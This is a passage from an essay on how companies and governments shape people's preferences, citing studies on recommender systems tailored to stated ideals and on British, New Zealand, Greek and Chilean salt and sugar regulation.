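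Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained models to predict each answer. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and most of them received an article chosen by one of the models.

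The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. 40% chose to read the "ideal" article, compared with 52% for the "actual" one. Everyone then read the article they had been assigned. Those assigned the ideal article enjoyed it less (3.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02) but felt better off for having read it (3.91, compared with 3.20). They were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

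A recommender that counted clicks would have picked the other articles. The study is therefore good evidence that asking people provides information their clicks don't. But it covers only one article per person, and wanting to read an article is different from wanting one's tastes to change. Stated ideals can also change, and a company that profits from the answers has a reason to influence them.

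People may be fairly good at predicting what they will like in the near future. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that a person's guess about a movie predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals reduced the error by a quarter. But the most confident people were somewhat too optimistic, and people did not answer most requests for a guess. Predicting how a year of eating salty crackers would feel is probably harder, because people underestimate how much their wants will change.

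Asking buyers afterward whether they approve is riskier. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalization changed how people made decisions with an AI's help but did not detectably change how they rated the AI. People felt more influenced when the AI used personal context, but noticing this did not seem to help them resist. A company that asked only whether customers were satisfied would have missed the influence.

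### Rules from outside the company

Governments judge recipes by their effect on health, a privileged standard in the terms of the eight objectives, and use targets, taxes or labels to make food companies take it into account. This has changed what companies gain from a recipe without governments deciding whose taste should count.

In 2003, Britain began a salt reduction program that set voluntary targets for about 85 kinds of food and later lowered them in steps. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. *Salt content of sauces in the UK and China* reports that average salt intake fell from 9.5 g a day in 2003 to 8.1 g in 2011. The goal had been 6 g by 2010. New recipes may not explain the whole drop, because the government also ran an education campaign,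 and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34% to 43%.

Shared targets have an advantage over one company's efforts. A baker who cuts salt alone may lose customers to saltier bread before their tastes adjust, but this is less likely if all bakers cut it together. Bread companies in New Zealand lowered salt over 20 years without using salt substitutes, according to *Food Reformulation in New Zealand*. Voluntary targets work less well when many small producers can ignore them. *Voluntary Food Reformulation Initiatives Failed to Reduce the Salt Content of Artisanal Breads in Greece* gives an example, and also notes that in 2023 no country was on track to meet governments' pledge to cut sodium intake by 30% by 2030.

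These programs measured salt in food and in people's diets, not taste preferences. The salt trials make it likely that tastes shifted too, but steady sales of less salty bread can't confirm that they did.

Taxes change the score directly. A tax worth 10% of each intense pack would lower the intense recipe's four-period score from 26.375 to 23.7, just below the plain recipe's 24. A company that looked much further ahead would compare 8 intense packs a period with 6 plain ones, so only a tax above 25% would make it choose the plain recipe.

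Britain's soft drinks levy, which began in April 2018, charges makers and importers according to how much sugar their drinks contain. A company can avoid it by keeping sugar below 5 g per 100 ml. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* tracked the drinks sold by one large supermarket. When the levy began, the share of eligible drinks below that threshold jumped by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 12), and it kept rising gradually until March 2020. The share in the highest tax band, at 8 g or more, fell by 6 points at the start. The data begin in November 2017, so these figures leave out any earlier recipe changes.

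*Did the sweetness of beverages change*, a study of Chilean drinks, notes that companies often replace sugar with other sweeteners and probably want to change the taste as little as possible. A tax can therefore reduce the sugar people drink without much effect on what they like. If the new drink tastes the same, buyers' earlier and later selves may both accept it, so this is one of the few changes that could pass ParetoUD.

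*Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* reports that the British diet became less sweet overall between 2008 and 2019. That does not show that people came to like sweetness less, and the trials of less sweet diets give little reason to think they did.

In 2016, a Chilean law required black warning labels on foods high in calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat, restricted their marketing to children under 14, and banned their sale in schools. The limits that defined "high" became stricter in three phases over four years. After the labels arrived, the share of packaged products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%, according to *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*. A warning label can reduce sales, so companies had a reason to bring recipes just under a limit, but much less reason to go further.

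Chileans also bought less of the labeled food, and less sugar, sodium and saturated fat overall. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* attributes this partly to new recipes and partly to changes in what people chose. Since the three measures came in together, we can't tell from these totals how much the marketing limits contributed. Those limits are the part of the law aimed most directly at how children's preferences form. Testing whether they worked would require following children's tastes for years.
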